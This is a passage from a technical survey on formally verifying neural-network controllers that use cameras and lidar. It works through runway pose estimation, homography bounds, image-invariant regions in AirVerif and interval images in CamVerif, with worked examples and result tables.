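The experiment used a model runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long, filmed by an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel and so mostly records outlines. Preparing the filters for 27 cells and 640 by 480 pixel images took about nine hours. Santa Cruz and Shoukry work through two of the 1,320 recorded images in detail. The filter found the runway in both, with final errors of 0.078 and 0.045. These errors aren't small for a region that spanned only 0.2 m in height, 0.2 m in distance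 and 0.2 radians in pitch. On one of the two images, a standard line detector without the masks reported several false lines.

### Warping a photograph of a flat surface

The methods so far draw the target from its measurements, so anything painted on it that the model omits is lost. Durand and colleagues start from a photograph and calculate how the flat surface in it would look from other camera poses. Any two views of the same plane are related by a homography, a map that takes the pixel at (u₀, v₀) in one view to a pixel in the other whose coordinates are ratios of linear expressions in u₀ and v₀. A 3 by 3 matrix holds the coefficients:

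H = K·(R − t·nᵀ/d)·K⁻¹

K contains the focal length and the image centre, R is the camera's rotation, t is its movement, n is the direction perpendicular to the plane, and d is the plane's distance from the camera. Because t appears only as t/d, moving 10 cm has half the effect when the plane is twice as far away. When t is zero, n and d disappear from the formula, so the scene doesn't need to be flat if the camera only turns on the spot.

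If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel in column u of the new image takes its colour from this column of the photo:

u₀ = c + f·(f·sin ψ + (u − c)·cos ψ) / (f·cos ψ − (u − c)·sin ψ)

Here f is the focal length in pixels and c is the centre column. When the camera from the worked example turns by 1°, the shift is 4.4 pixels in the centre of the image and 5.1 at the right-hand edge. Rotating, scaling or sliding the photo in its own plane cannot reproduce this uneven shift.

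To get linear bounds on each pixel's colour, Durand and colleagues extend a method for flat transformations from *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten and colleagues, 2024). The method fits lines to sampled colours and shifts them until they are guaranteed to bound the colour, which requires a limit on how fast the colour can change. Because of the division, the rate of change is infinite where the denominator is zero. For sideways turns in their images, the denominator is zero only at angles between 72° and 90°, far outside the ranges they verify. Inside those ranges, u₀ changes fastest either at one end of the range or at one other angle, for which they have a formula. Three evaluations therefore give the limit for the column, and two give the limit for the row.

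They bound each pixel's curve with two lines above and two below, and compare their program with Batten and colleagues' method on flat rotations. At 5°, their program bounded the pixels of a handwritten digit in 7 seconds, against 88 for the other method, and those of a small colour photo in 99 seconds, against 910. At 20° the speedup was smaller (36 seconds against 90 for the digit, and 531 against 891 for the photo), and the bounds were up to 7% tighter.

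The bounds are therefore good, but the networks did badly in verification. With the camera pitching by up to 5°, the verifier certified 5% of the digits and 10% of the colour photos. On networks that classify traffic signs, it certified nothing for any of the six types of movement, and 178 attempts ran out of time. These failures do not by themselves show that the networks misclassify any image.

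Durand and colleagues also tested a real application, a classifier that shows the pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify 16% of the test images when the camera moved by up to 10 cm, but only 1% when it turned by up to 1°. The worked example suggests that turns are so much harder to certify because, at a distance of 400 m, a 1° turn shifts the picture as much as a 7 m sideways move. Even the 16% looks poor, since a 10 cm move at that distance shifts the runway's corner by only about a sixteenth of a pixel. The classifier had not been trained to be robust, which probably explains much of the result.

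### From an image back to the camera pose

Any method that maps a set of poses to a set of pixels can also be used in reverse, to find the poses consistent with an observed pixel. In the earlier example, the aircraft is between 400 and 500 m from the runway. If its camera shows the near left corner in column 88 and row 128, the row puts 250·50/z between 28 and 29, so the distance is between 431 and 446 m. The column then puts x between 19.0 and 21.4 m, so the aircraft is at most 1.0 m left and 1.4 m right of the centreline. This one pixel reduces the uncertainty from 100 m to 15 m in distance and from 10 m to 2.5 m sideways, and the result is certain as long as the pixel contains the corner.

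*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) does this for all six pose coordinates and for any flat target made of convex polygons, such as painted runway digits. The method has a forward and a backward half.

The forward half encloses all images from a box of poses. It first replaces the sine and cosine of each uncertain angle with a straight line plus an error. For an angle x between 30° and 90°, for example, sin x stays within 0.0602 of 0.4851·x + 0.2981, with x in radians. It then applies the rotation, the translation and the division by depth to the whole box, using a set representation called a polynomial zonotope. This writes every quantity as a formula in a few shared variables between −1 and 1, one for each pose coordinate, plus an error term. A distance between 400 and 500 m could become 450 + 50·α, with the same α appearing wherever the distance does. Each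 corner of the target becomes a small region of the image. The method draws an outline around the regions of all the corners of a polygon and marks every pixel inside it.

The marked pixels include every pixel that the target could light up from any pose in the box, but they don't show which pixels are certain to be lit. As an interval image, the result therefore supplies only upper bounds. In the row of the runway example, columns 96 to 103 would be uncertain, although the runway covers them from every position. A controller's proof might need lower bounds too, which would require also calculating which pixels lie inside the polygon for every pose. Ladner and colleagues mention abstract rendering as another use for this half. The error terms are on average 18.6% of the size of the main terms, so the corner regions are fairly tight.

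The backward half starts from a real image. Before the flight, the program splits the space of poses into boxes and stores the marked pixels for each one. During the flight, it discards every box whose marked pixels fail to cover the lit pixels of the image, with an allowance for noise. For each remaining box, it draws an outline around the lit pixels inside each corner's region, since one of them must contain the true corner. Because the corner's position is a formula in the shared numbers, the outline becomes a set of linear inequalities on the pose. The true pose must lie in the part of the remaining boxes that satisfies the inequalities from all the corners.

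Ladner and colleagues simulated a landing with the same 200 by 200 pixel camera as in the worked example. They drew 100 random poses at distances of 50 to 350 m and repeated the test with different runway markings:

| Target | Preparation | Boxes | Boxes left after discarding (average) | Share of pose space left, discarding only | Share left, with inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits "30" | 1.86 h | 5,979 | 42 | 1.29% | 0.16% |
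| Letter "R" | 0.53 h | 3,966 | 29 | 4.28% | 0.30% |
| Stripes | 0.17 h | 1,405 | 31 | 4.82% | 0.64% |

Each image took two to three seconds, and the certified set contained the true pose every time. The shares of pose space are volumes in six dimensions, so if the shrinkage were spread evenly over the six coordinates, a set with 0.16% of the volume would still span about a third of each coordinate's range. The sets are tight when the camera is near the target and long when it is far away, where many poses give almost the same picture.

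They also tested the method on 138 real images of a slow-vehicle sign from an event camera. They allowed up to 1% of the pixels (3,072) to be wrong, a limit they chose by looking at the data. They also assumed that noise never switches off the pixels along the sign's edges, since event cameras detect edges reliably. The certified set again contained the true pose every time. It covered 5.5% of the pose space for raw images and 1.2% after simple noise removal. The guarantee would not cover a new image with more noise than the limit allows.

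### Training a pose estimator against a geometric model

Ladner and colleagues compute a new set of poses for each image, which takes seconds. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) aim for an estimator that runs in milliseconds and has one error bound covering all poses.

The geometric generative model extends NNLander-VeriF's camera network, whose weights are set by hand, to six pose coordinates and filled shapes. A pixel is inside a convex polygon if it is on the same side of every edge. To test this, the network computes a signed number for each edge. The sum of the absolute values equals the absolute value of the sum only when all the signs agree. More complicated targets are combinations of polygons, and a stop sign takes eight. At 640 by 480 pixels, the largest layer has 6.1 million neurons for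 a slow-vehicle sign with 9 corners and 47.3 million for runway markings with 76 corners. An image takes 3.5 milliseconds for the sign and 31 milliseconds for the runway. An ordinary renderer would produce the same pictures, but the later steps can work with the network form.

They generate images from random poses and train a second network, the estimator, to recover the pose from the image. Then they test the estimator on a regular grid of poses, 50 mm and 5° apart, and record the largest error ε. For the sign, the grid has 1.58 million poses. The bound for every pose, including those between grid points, is

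error ≤ (δ + η)·(L₁·L₂ + 1) + ε

where η is the grid step, L₁ limits how much the image can change per unit of camera movement, and L₂ limits how much the estimator's answer can change per unit of change in the image. The largest distance between two poses with the same image is δ. The reasoning is that any pose is within η of a grid pose, where the error is at most ε. Moving from one to the other changes the true pose by at most η and the answer by at most L₁·L₂·η.

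Restricting the estimator's weights during training keeps L₂ small, at 0.165 for the sign. L₁ is taken to be 1, and δ to be 0 because no two grid poses gave the same image. The bound on position is then 50·1.165 + 375.4 = 434 mm.

The proof assumes a finite L₁, but none exists. A black-and-white pixel flips at an exact camera position, so an arbitrarily small movement can change the image by a whole pixel. The masks against clutter rely on the same assumption. They are built by sampling poses less than 1/L₁ apart, on the argument that neighbouring images differ by less than one pixel and must therefore be identical. If that were true, every pose would give the same image, since steps of that size can connect any two poses. So masks made this way could miss pixels, and the error bound doesn't follow from the proof as it stands.

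For position, the effect is easy to bound. Two black-and-white images of 640 by 480 pixels are at most √307,200 ≈ 554 apart, so the estimator's answers for them can differ by at most 0.165·554 = 92 mm. Using this in place of L₁·L₂·η raises the bound from 434 to 517 mm. For the angles, where the authors apply the same constant in degrees, this substitution would give 92°, which is too large to be useful. A proper fix needs a limit on how many pixels can flip between neighbouring grid poses, which the forward half of Ladner and colleagues' method could probably help provide.

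Even at face value, the bounds are loose. For the sign, seen from 0.35 to 1.5 m away, they are 434 mm and 21.8°. For a runway model 30 cm long, seen from 1.2 to 4 m away, they are 2,033 mm and 31.5°. Nearly all of each bound comes from ε, the estimator's worst error on the grid, and very little from the geometry. Median errors are much smaller, at 57 mm for the sign and 128 mm for the runway.

Classical solvers, which find the corners in the image and calculate the pose from them, were usually far more accurate than the trained estimator. The best had a median error of 3.7 mm on the sign. But it gave a usable answer for only 84% of the poses, and some of those answers were wrong by as much as 66°, because the sign looks the same after a turn of 120°. The trained estimator always answered, and its error never exceeded 11.5° on the same test. It avoids the ambiguity because the range of poses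 excludes the confusable orientations.

### Where the flat model stops

All of these methods produce tight bounds because the shapes are simple. Short formulas give the corner positions, the edges are straight, and only a few curves and divisions loosen the bounds. Computation grows mainly with the number of pixels and corners, and much of it happens before the vehicle moves.

Apart from the homographies, the models produce black-and-white shapes with no texture or background, and controllers trained on ordinary photographs don't take such images as input. The system must first convert the camera's picture, and the guarantee then depends on that conversion. In the 2026 experiments, Santa Cruz and colleagues collected events over windows of a tenth of a second, averaged ten of the resulting frames, applied a brightness threshold and deleted small specks. This works for a camera in a laboratory,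 but an aircraft flying at 25 m/s would move up to 25 m while the system gathered one image.

Proofs for landing systems that work on photographs are still some way off. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, examine a system in which a large neural network finds the four runway corners and a classical solver computes the aircraft's position from them. They search for the worst combination of camera roll and image contrast by dividing the ranges into rectangles and concentrating on those that could still contain it. This narrowed the search to less than a fifth of the range within ten rounds. But they don't know how fast the error can change, so the search is guaranteed to find the worst case only if it runs forever. Attacks that followed the network's gradients did worse than random sampling, so passing such an attack is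 weak evidence of safety. Even on unaltered images, the median position error was about 200 m, and they counted only errors above 1,000 m as failures.

A homography keeps the texture of the surface but can't handle objects that rise above the plane. For example, a truck 4 m high on the runway, 400 m ahead of the camera, hides the 35 m of runway behind it when the camera is at an altitude of 50 m, and 76 m when the camera is at 25 m. The camera's position therefore affects which pixels show runway and which show truck in a way that a single plane can't represent. To bound such an image, a method has to determine which object is in front at every pixel, for every pose in the set.

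## Regions of camera positions that give identical images

For mesh scenes, Habeeb and colleagues divide the set of camera positions into image-invariant regions, cells so small that the image is exactly the same from every position in a cell. This avoids having to work out which surfaces are in front for a whole set of positions at once. Rendering one image and running the controller network on it once gives the command for the infinitely many positions in a cell.

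Cells of camera positions that give identical images exist because a digital image has a limited number of pixels. When the camera moves slightly, every corner of every object shifts on the image plane, but in the renderer studied, a triangle's picture changes only when one of its corners crosses from one pixel into the next.

### The positions that keep a vertex in its pixel

The renderer finds the pixel that each of a triangle's three corners (vertices) falls into and moves the vertex to the top left corner of that pixel. It then colours every pixel whose centre lies inside the moved triangle, mixing the colours of the vertices. The triangle's image therefore depends only on which pixel each vertex falls into.

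Suppose the camera is at (x, y, z) and faces along the negative z-axis. A vertex at (x₀, y₀, z₀) then falls into the pixel column

a = ⌊l·(x₀ − x) / (w·(z − z₀))⌋

where l is the focal length, w is the width of a pixel on the film, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Columns count from the centre of the image. The vertex stays in column a as long as

a ≤ l·(x₀ − x) / (w·(z − z₀)) < a + 1

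Because the vertex is in front of the camera, z − z₀ is positive, and one can multiply it out:

a·w·(z − z₀) ≤ l·(x₀ − x) < (a + 1)·w·(z − z₀)

The inequalities no longer contain products of unknowns, so each one restricts the camera to one side of a plane. The columns give two planes and the rows give two more. At a distance D from the vertex, the two column planes are w·D/l apart, so the camera can move within a strip of that width.

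The drone camera in the experiments has the same 35 mm focal length and 25.07 mm film as the camera in the pinhole example, but it is only 49 pixels across, so each pixel is 0.51 mm wide. For a vertex 14.5 m away, the strip is 0.51·14.5/35 ≈ 0.21 m wide. With 1,920 pixels across the same film, it would be only 5.4 mm wide. The strip narrows in proportion as the camera approaches the vertex. The positions that keep a vertex in one pixel, counting both column and row, form a pyramid with its tip at the vertex.

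A triangle has three such pyramids, and the cell is their intersection. One of Habeeb and colleagues' examples is a triangle with corners at (−1, 6, 180), (2, 6, 180) and (2, 1, 180), seen from (0.1, 4.5, 194.5). With the 49-pixel camera, the left corner stays in its pixel column when the camera's x-coordinate is between 0.060 and 0.272, and the two right corners stay in theirs when it is between 0.092 and 0.304. Both conditions hold between 0.092 and 0.272. The same calculation for the rows gives camera heights between 4.473 and 4.579. At this distance, the camera can be anywhere in an 18 by 11 cm rectangle without changing any pixel.

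Every slice of the cell at a fixed distance is a rectangle like this one, and Habeeb and colleagues describe the cell as a frustum, which is a pyramid with its top cut off. The inequalities limit this cell to distances between 13.9 and 14.8 m, because the triangle looks too tall for its top and bottom corners to stay in their rows when the camera is nearer, and too short when it is further away. If the camera flies straight ahead from the starting point, the image changes after 6 cm, when the right-hand corners move into the next column.

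When a triangle runs off the edge of the picture, the renderer cuts it along that edge, which creates new vertices. All camera positions in a cell must then also have the same triangle sides crossing the same picture edges, with each crossing point in the same pixel. Multiplying out these conditions also gives linear inequalities in the camera position, so the cell is still a polyhedron that standard software can handle.

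This depends on the renderer moving vertices to pixel corners. Ordinary graphics software tracks vertices much more finely, often to 1/256 of a pixel, so an edge can cross a pixel's centre while both of its end points stay in the same pixels as before. On a grid that fine, the 21 cm strip would be about 0.8 mm wide.

### Which triangle is in front

Even if every vertex stays in its pixel, the image can change if the depth order of overlapping triangles changes.

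Within a cell, the depth order of triangles that lie wholly inside the picture cannot change. The renderer calculates a triangle's depth at a pixel as a weighted average of the depths of its three vertices, with weights that depend on where the pixel's centre lies in the moved triangle. The moved triangle is the same throughout a cell, so the weights are too. Since the camera always faces the same way, flying 5 cm forward reduces every vertex's depth, and therefore every average, by 5 cm, while moving sideways or upwards changes none of them. For example, two triangles at depths of 11.6 and 12.0 m end up at 11.55 and 11.95 m, so the same one stays in front.

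Triangles cut by the edge of the picture are an exception that Habeeb and colleagues' proof does not cover. The cut creates a new vertex that slides along the triangle's side as the camera moves, so its depth doesn't change by the same amount as the others. Suppose a road runs off the bottom of the picture, and its new vertices stay, say, 8 m from the camera during forward flight. At some pixel the road has a depth of 30.00 m, with 40% of the weight on the new vertices, and an obstacle has a depth of 30.01 m. After 5 cm of flight, the road is at 29.97 m and the obstacle at 29.96 m, so the obstacle is now in front although no vertex has changed pixels. A new vertex also changes colour as it slides, unless the triangle is all one colour. Such cases are probably rare, and the change of order is easy to rule out by adding a linear inequality to the cell that keeps one triangle nearer than the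 other at that pixel.

Rotation is harder to handle. If the camera turns 1° to the right, a point 14.5 m ahead and 5 m to the right becomes about 9 cm deeper, and a point 5 m to the left becomes about 9 cm nearer, so the depths no longer change together. The inequalities also stop being linear, because they contain sines and cosines of the camera's angle. There are still cells in which the image is constant, up to 0.84° wide near the centre of the 49-pixel image, but their sides are curved. Ladner and colleagues' straight-line approximations of sine and cosine do allow for rotation, but they enclose the images from a box of poses and don't give exact cells.

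Habeeb and colleagues suggest a way to let the vehicle turn without making the angle an unknown. If a command always turns the vehicle by the same amount, all positions in a cell still share one heading after the turn, so that heading is a fixed number when computing the next round of cells. This works only if the heading is known exactly at the start, which it would not be on a real vehicle.

### From cells to a proof

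In the model, the drone is a point that flies at constant velocity from one image to the next. Its network commands it to fly straight ahead, 30° to the left or 30° to the right, without turning its camera. The task is to prove that the drone, from every position in a starting region, crosses a finishing plane without touching any triangle on the way.

The program first uses Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical constraints, to find a position in the starting region. It computes the cell around that position, removes the cell from the region and repeats these steps until nothing is left. Then it renders one image per cell and runs the network on it.

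All points in a cell receive the same command, so the cell moves as a rigid block. The space it sweeps through consists exactly of the paths of its points. If the swept space touches a triangle, the program reports the vehicle as unsafe. Otherwise it discards any part of the block beyond the finishing plane, cuts the rest into new cells and repeats the procedure on them. The procedure must end because every command moves the vehicle forward by at least some minimum distance.

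Cut triangles aside, the program reports "safe" if and only if every trajectory is safe. Unlike the enlarged reachable sets of other methods, each set here contains only positions that the modelled vehicle reaches, so any collision the program finds is one the modelled vehicle would have. This exactness depends on the vehicle's simple motion. For a vehicle with more complicated dynamics, Habeeb and colleagues would replace each new region with a slightly larger one, so a reported collision could be false.

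The program also needs only to run the network on an image, without computing linear bounds or case-splitting on ReLUs, so a larger network adds little computation.

### The same idea with laser beams

An earlier partition of this kind shows how much a constant image simplifies verification. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) considers a robot that moves on a flat floor among polygonal obstacles. Its lidar sends out laser beams in fixed directions and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. Like the drone, the robot never turns its sensor.

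Distance readings change with almost any movement, so no useful region gives identical readings. Sun and colleagues instead divide the floor into regions where each beam hits the same wall from every position, which makes each reading a linear function of the robot's position. For example, if a beam leaves at 60° to the x-axis and hits a wall along x = 10, its length is (10 − x)/cos 60° = 2(10 − x).

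A beam switches from one wall to another when it grazes a corner. The positions from which it grazes a given corner lie on a line that starts at the corner and runs opposite to the beam. The algorithm draws this line for every corner and beam, stopping where it meets an obstacle. Together with the walls, these lines divide the floor into the regions. Computing the 111 regions for 8 corners and 8 beams takes a fraction of a second, while computing the 142,487 regions for 12 corners and 298 beams takes 87 seconds.

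The network is hard to analyze because the readings vary within a region, so running it once doesn't show how it behaves throughout the region. Sun and colleagues use a solver to decide, for a pair of regions, whether the network could steer the robot from some position in one to some position in the other. The solver has to consider which ReLUs are active and which output zero. Preparing a region beforehand can rule out most of these on-off patterns. In one region, only 11 of the 4.3 billion patterns of a 32-neuron network were possible. But preparing a single region took three and a half hours for a network with 182 neurons in two hidden layers, and just as long for one with 62 neurons in three.

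Once the possible moves between regions are known, the method marks every region that touches an obstacle, then works backwards to mark every region that can lead to a marked one. Starting positions in the remaining regions are safe. The result is sound but not exact, because the method marks a whole region even if only one of its positions leads to a collision. Sun and colleagues timed the stages separately on different networks and floor plans, so their figures don't show how long a complete proof for one robot would take.

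### How the cells multiply

The camera method makes the network easy to analyse but produces many cells. Mitra and colleagues note that the only general limit on the number of cells is the number of possible images, which has more than 17,000 digits for a colour image of 49 by 49 pixels.

The widths of the strips give a more useful estimate. Habeeb and colleagues mostly start from a cube with 1 cm sides. For a vertex 14.5 m away, the column boundaries are 21.2 cm apart, so the chance that one passes through the cube is about 1 in 21. The row boundaries are 15.8 cm apart, so the chance is about 1 in 16. If 786 vertices, the number in their largest scene, were all in view at about that distance, an average of 37 column boundaries and 50 row boundaries would cross the cube and divide its front face into about 1,900 rectangles. With 10,000 vertices there would be about 300,000 rectangles. With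 786 vertices and a camera of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, there would be about 1.6 million.

These figures exclude the boundaries that the camera crosses by moving forward, which add more cells. They are also based on no boundaries coinciding, although many would in a scene with aligned walls. They cover only the first step. The program divides every cell again after it has moved, and Habeeb and colleagues state that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of steps.

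A second version of the algorithm therefore groups all cells that lead to the same command and moves their convex hull (the smallest convex shape containing them all) as a single block. With three commands, a region has at most three successors, however many cells it contains.

The hull can include positions that do not belong to the group. Suppose a row of positions is 5 cm wide, and the network's command is "left" in the first 2 cm, "right" in the next 1 cm and "left" in the last 2 cm. The hull of the "left" group is the whole row, so the calculation also moves the middle centimetre to the left, although the drone never moves left from there. If the moved hull then hits an obstacle, the collision may be false. To check, the program goes back to the individual cells. It finds the part of each cell that would really collide, moves that part back by one step and keeps only what overlaps with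 the cells of the previous group. It repeats this until nothing is left or it reaches the starting region. It reports a collision only if it reaches the starting region, so the answer is as exact as before.

Grouping relies on the network choosing from a short list of commands. A controller that outputs a continuous value, such as a brake pressure between 0 and 1, would usually give a slightly different output for each image, so almost no two cells could share a group.

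### What AirVerif could prove

Habeeb and colleagues built both versions into a tool called AirVerif. They tested it on a model of a road-following quadcopter whose network has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The scenes showed a road with tree-like obstacles and had between 16 and 286 triangles. The finishing plane was 9.5 m ahead. The version without grouping had a limit of 30 minutes. These are some of the results:

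| Edges in the scene | Without grouping | With grouping | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 54 s | 2 min 58 s | safe |
| 39 | 3 min 42 s | 3 min 15 s | safe |
| 66 | undecided | 4 min | safe |
| 78 | 5 min 34 s | 1 min 3 s | unsafe |
| 186 | undecided | 18 min 16 s | safe |
| 313 | undecided | 40 min 9 s | safe |
| 636 | undecided | 27 min 38 s | safe |
| 786, quarter-size start | undecided | 16 min | safe |
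| 786, different start | 1 min 9 s | over 45 min | unsafe |

In the 18 tests, the version without grouping proved safety twice, found a collision seven times and ran out of time nine times. With grouping, AirVerif reached a verdict in every test. The version without grouping was often faster at finding a collision, because it follows one cell to the end before generating the next, while the version with grouping first generates all the cells of a region.

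In the largest scene, the solver could not list all the cells of the 1 cm starting cube in the time allowed, so the proof covers only a quarter of the cube. Even the full cube is a very small starting region, because it would be hard to place a real drone to within a centimetre.

Cells are also useful for finding crashes. Habeeb and colleagues wrote a third algorithm that first searches cells whose command points towards nearby obstacles. They compared it with simulations from random positions ranked in the same way, giving each method 30 minutes per scene. In seven of nine tests, the simulations found no collisions, while the cell search found between 1 and 12. Only a few trajectories crash in those scenes, so random starting points easily miss them, whereas a cell includes every point within it. In the two scenes where crashes were common, simulation found more collisions than the cell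 search, 23 against 8 in one and 15 against 3 in the other.

Habeeb and colleagues report that in later tests AirVerif hung on every scene with more than 700 edges, and in one with 5,187 edges it took over nine hours to find 22 cells. The number of cells is therefore only part of the problem, because each one also takes a long time to find. To find the next cell, the solver needs a position outside all the previous ones. Each of those is a polyhedron defined by thousands of inequalities, and the new position could be outside it by violating any one of them.

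## Interval images of scenes built from triangles

Habeeb and colleagues compute one interval image for a whole region of camera positions instead of listing cells, then use a network verifier to find which commands are possible for that image. Their tool, CamVerif, uses the same kind of renderer as AirVerif, and the camera again never turns.

### One triangle at a time

Image-invariant regions multiply because each vertex's boundaries cut across all the others', so the new algorithm first treats each triangle as if it were alone in the scene. Over a 1 cm cube of camera positions, a triangle 14.5 m from the 49-pixel drone camera has only about 1.4 different pictures on average. This estimate uses the same rough count that gave 300,000 cells for a scene with 10,000 vertices. If that scene has as many triangles as vertices, it needs only about 14,000 small pictures.

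For each picture, the algorithm stores the triangle's colour at the pixels it covers and the background colour elsewhere. It also stores a range of depths for each pixel, because the distance to the triangle changes within the region even when the picture doesn't. It finds the smallest and largest depth of each vertex over the region, then averages the smallest depths and the largest depths separately, using the pixel's usual weights. For example, if the region is half a metre deep, the three vertices lie at depths of 10 to 10.5, 10.4 to 10.9 and 12 to 12.5 m, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then the pixel's depth is between 10.52 and 11.02 m. Pixels outside the triangle get an infinite depth.

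The algorithm then merges the triangle's pictures into an interval depth-image by taking the lowest and highest value of each colour channel and of the depth at each pixel. If the triangle covers a pixel in one picture and misses it in another, the pixel's depth range extends to infinity and its colour range includes the background.

### Dropping what is certainly hidden

Habeeb and colleagues merge triangle colours with a depth-based union, which leaves out triangles that are certainly hidden. Merging the colours of all triangles would also be sound, but a tree behind a wall would then widen the colour range of the wall's pixels. At each pixel, the algorithm finds m, the smallest upper depth limit of any triangle. It drops every triangle whose lower depth limit exceeds m and merges the colours of the rest. If m is finite, the triangle it belongs to covers the pixel from every position in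 the region, at a depth of m or less, so the dropped triangles are always hidden.

One example has a red triangle in front of a green one, a white background and a 10 by 10 pixel camera. Viewed from different points in the region, the red triangle produces four different images and the green one produces two.

| Pixel | Red triangle | Green triangle | m | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | always covers it, depth 10 to 10.5 | sometimes covers it, depth 20 to ∞ | 10.5 | red only |
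| (8, 3) | sometimes covers it, depth 10 to ∞ | sometimes covers it, depth 20 to ∞ | ∞ | both |

Pixel (6, 3) is pure red, (255, 0, 0), in the interval image. Without the depth test, the second triangle's green and white would have widened its range to every possible colour. Pixel (8, 3) can be only red, white or green, but together these make all three channels range from 0 to 255. Its range therefore contains all 16.8 million colours, including blue and black.

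If all three colours actually occur, no interval image can be tighter. The algorithm includes white because each triangle misses the pixel from some position, but it doesn't check whether both ever miss it from the same position. If they never do, the blue channel is always 0, yet the computed range is still 0 to 255.

The computed colour range of a pixel can be too wide where two triangles meet. This must be common, because most surfaces consist of adjoining triangles. For example, a dark grey wall may be made of two triangles and stand against a white background. As the camera moves, the seam between the triangles passes over a pixel, so each triangle covers the pixel from some positions but not others. Together they always cover it, so the pixel is always dark grey, but its computed range runs from dark grey to white. Even a second solid wall behind the first doesn't help, because white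 is already in the colour ranges of the two front triangles. Treating the background as a separate surface at infinite depth would fix the two-wall case.

Depth ranges also lose information about how depths change together. If a poster hangs 5 mm in front of a wall and the region is 1 cm deep, the poster's depth might range from 10 to 10.01 m and the wall's from 10.005 to 10.015 m. The poster is always in front, since moving the camera forward reduces both depths equally. But because the ranges overlap, the algorithm keeps both surfaces and includes the wall's colour among the possible colours of every poster pixel.

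### Why no real image is left out

To prove that the interval image is sound, suppose that any given pixel shows triangle t at depth d from any given camera position in the region. The algorithm included the picture of t from that position when it merged the pictures, so t's colour range includes the true colour. The depth d is an average of the depths of t's three vertices. Each vertex's depth lies within its own limits, so d lies between the averages of those limits, which form t's depth range.

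It remains to show that the depth-based union keeps t. It would drop t only if some other triangle's upper depth limit were below t's lower limit. That triangle would then also cover the pixel from the chosen position, at a depth smaller than d, and the camera would see it instead of t. So the union keeps t, and the pixel's range contains the true colour. The published proof skips pixels that show only background, but the result holds for them too. Every triangle misses such a pixel from the chosen position, so every upper limit is infinite and the algorithm keeps everything, including the background colour.

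The algorithm printed by Habeeb and colleagues gives every pixel of a triangle the colour of the first vertex, which is correct for triangles of a single colour. But their scenes may have a different colour at each vertex, and the renderer blends them. If the first vertex is black and the other two are white, the printed rule makes every pixel exactly black, and the true images fall outside the interval image. The theorem therefore holds only for single-colour triangles, although averaging the colours with the same weights as the depths would extend it to triangles with several colours.

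The depth ranges solve the problem that cut triangles caused for the exact cells. The algorithm computes each new vertex's depth range over all its possible positions, so the interval image covers both depth orders.

### From the interval image to the next region

CamVerif first computes the interval image of the cube of starting positions. For each command the network can give (left, straight or right), it then uses α,β-CROWN to check whether any image in the interval image leads to that command. If none does, no camera position in the cube can lead to the command, and CamVerif prunes that direction. Otherwise, CamVerif keeps the direction, even though the image that leads to the command may be one that no camera position in the cube produces.

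For each remaining command, the program shifts the cube by one step of flight and checks the volume it sweeps through for collisions, as AirVerif does with its cells. If there are none, the shifted cube becomes a new region with its own interval image.

Loose bounds create extra branches, because a region can seem to allow two or three commands when it really allows one. Each false branch requires more interval images and may reach an obstacle that the vehicle would never meet. Loose bounds don't make the vehicle's position less precise, as they do in the reachable sets of other methods, because the cubes shift without growing.

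### Checking a collision

When a sweep touches a triangle, CamVerif must check whether the collision is real. Habeeb and colleagues give an example in which the interval images allow only "straight" from the first two regions, then both "left" and "right" from the third. On the left branch, the images again allow only "straight", and after two more steps the sweep hits a triangle.

The program first finds the positions in the last region that would have hit the triangle and shifts them back along the path. It doesn't need to check the two "straight" steps, because every position in those regions leads to that command. The step before them is the left turn from the third region, where the interval image allowed two commands, so the program must check whether the network turns left from any of the shifted positions.

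To check whether the collision is real, CamVerif computes a new interval image for only the suspect positions. They take up less space than the whole cube, so the image is usually tighter. If the new image allows only "left", the collision is real, because the first two steps were also certain. (If an earlier region had allowed several commands, CamVerif would have continued back to that region.) If the new image doesn't allow "left", the collision was a false alarm.

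If the result allows "left" and something else, the program encloses the suspect positions in a box, splits it into equal smaller boxes and tests each one. It keeps the boxes that certainly lead to "left", discards those that certainly don't and splits the rest again. After a fixed number of rounds, it divides the undecided boxes into exact image-invariant regions and renders one image for each region.

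The procedure still uses the slow method from AirVerif, but only for small leftover cells on paths that seem to end in a crash. The proof of the whole procedure therefore also assumes that the image is constant within each of these cells. In rare cases, the edge of the picture can make this assumption false.

### In what sense the answer is exact

Habeeb and colleagues prove that CamVerif is sound and complete, meaning that it reports "safe" if and only if every trajectory of the modelled vehicle is safe. Its loose bounds do not break this guarantee because they only add branches to the tree of regions, and the program checks any collision on an added branch before reporting it. The program also cannot miss a real collision, because every real trajectory follows some path in the tree.

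The program must also finish, which requires the tree of regions to be finite. It is finite because the network chooses from a finite set of directions and, as with AirVerif, every command guarantees some forward progress. This argument would not cover a car with a continuous brake command, which would have infinitely many directions, or a drone that can hover, which might not move forward. The camera's fixed orientation gives the leftover cells flat sides, which the solver can handle.

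The proof also assumes that α,β-CROWN answers every question, but verifiers have time limits. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the tool settled all the problems in several benchmarks but only 62.5% of those in a benchmark of vision transformers. A program can stay sound by keeping any direction that the verifier fails to rule out, though this creates more branches. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) also prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a bound on a network's exact output need not contain what the network computes in rounded arithmetic on a real machine.

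### What CamVerif could decide

Habeeb and colleagues tested the road-following drone from the AirVerif experiments, which has a 49 by 49 pixel camera, and a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line on the floor. The robot has a similar camera and a network of two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained this network on hand-labelled, computer-generated pictures of the warehouse. The road scenes include villages of buildings and trees, as well as two city areas generated from OpenStreetMap data, one of them in London.

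These are some of the results. In the last column, one of every three directions must remain, so 24 out of 36 is the most that can be pruned.

| Scene | Edges | Distance | AirVerif | CamVerif | Verdict | Directions pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 36 | 10.5 m | 3 min | 3 min | safe | 24 of 36 |
| Road | 39 | 10.5 m | 2 min | 3 h 9 min | safe | 124 of 252 |
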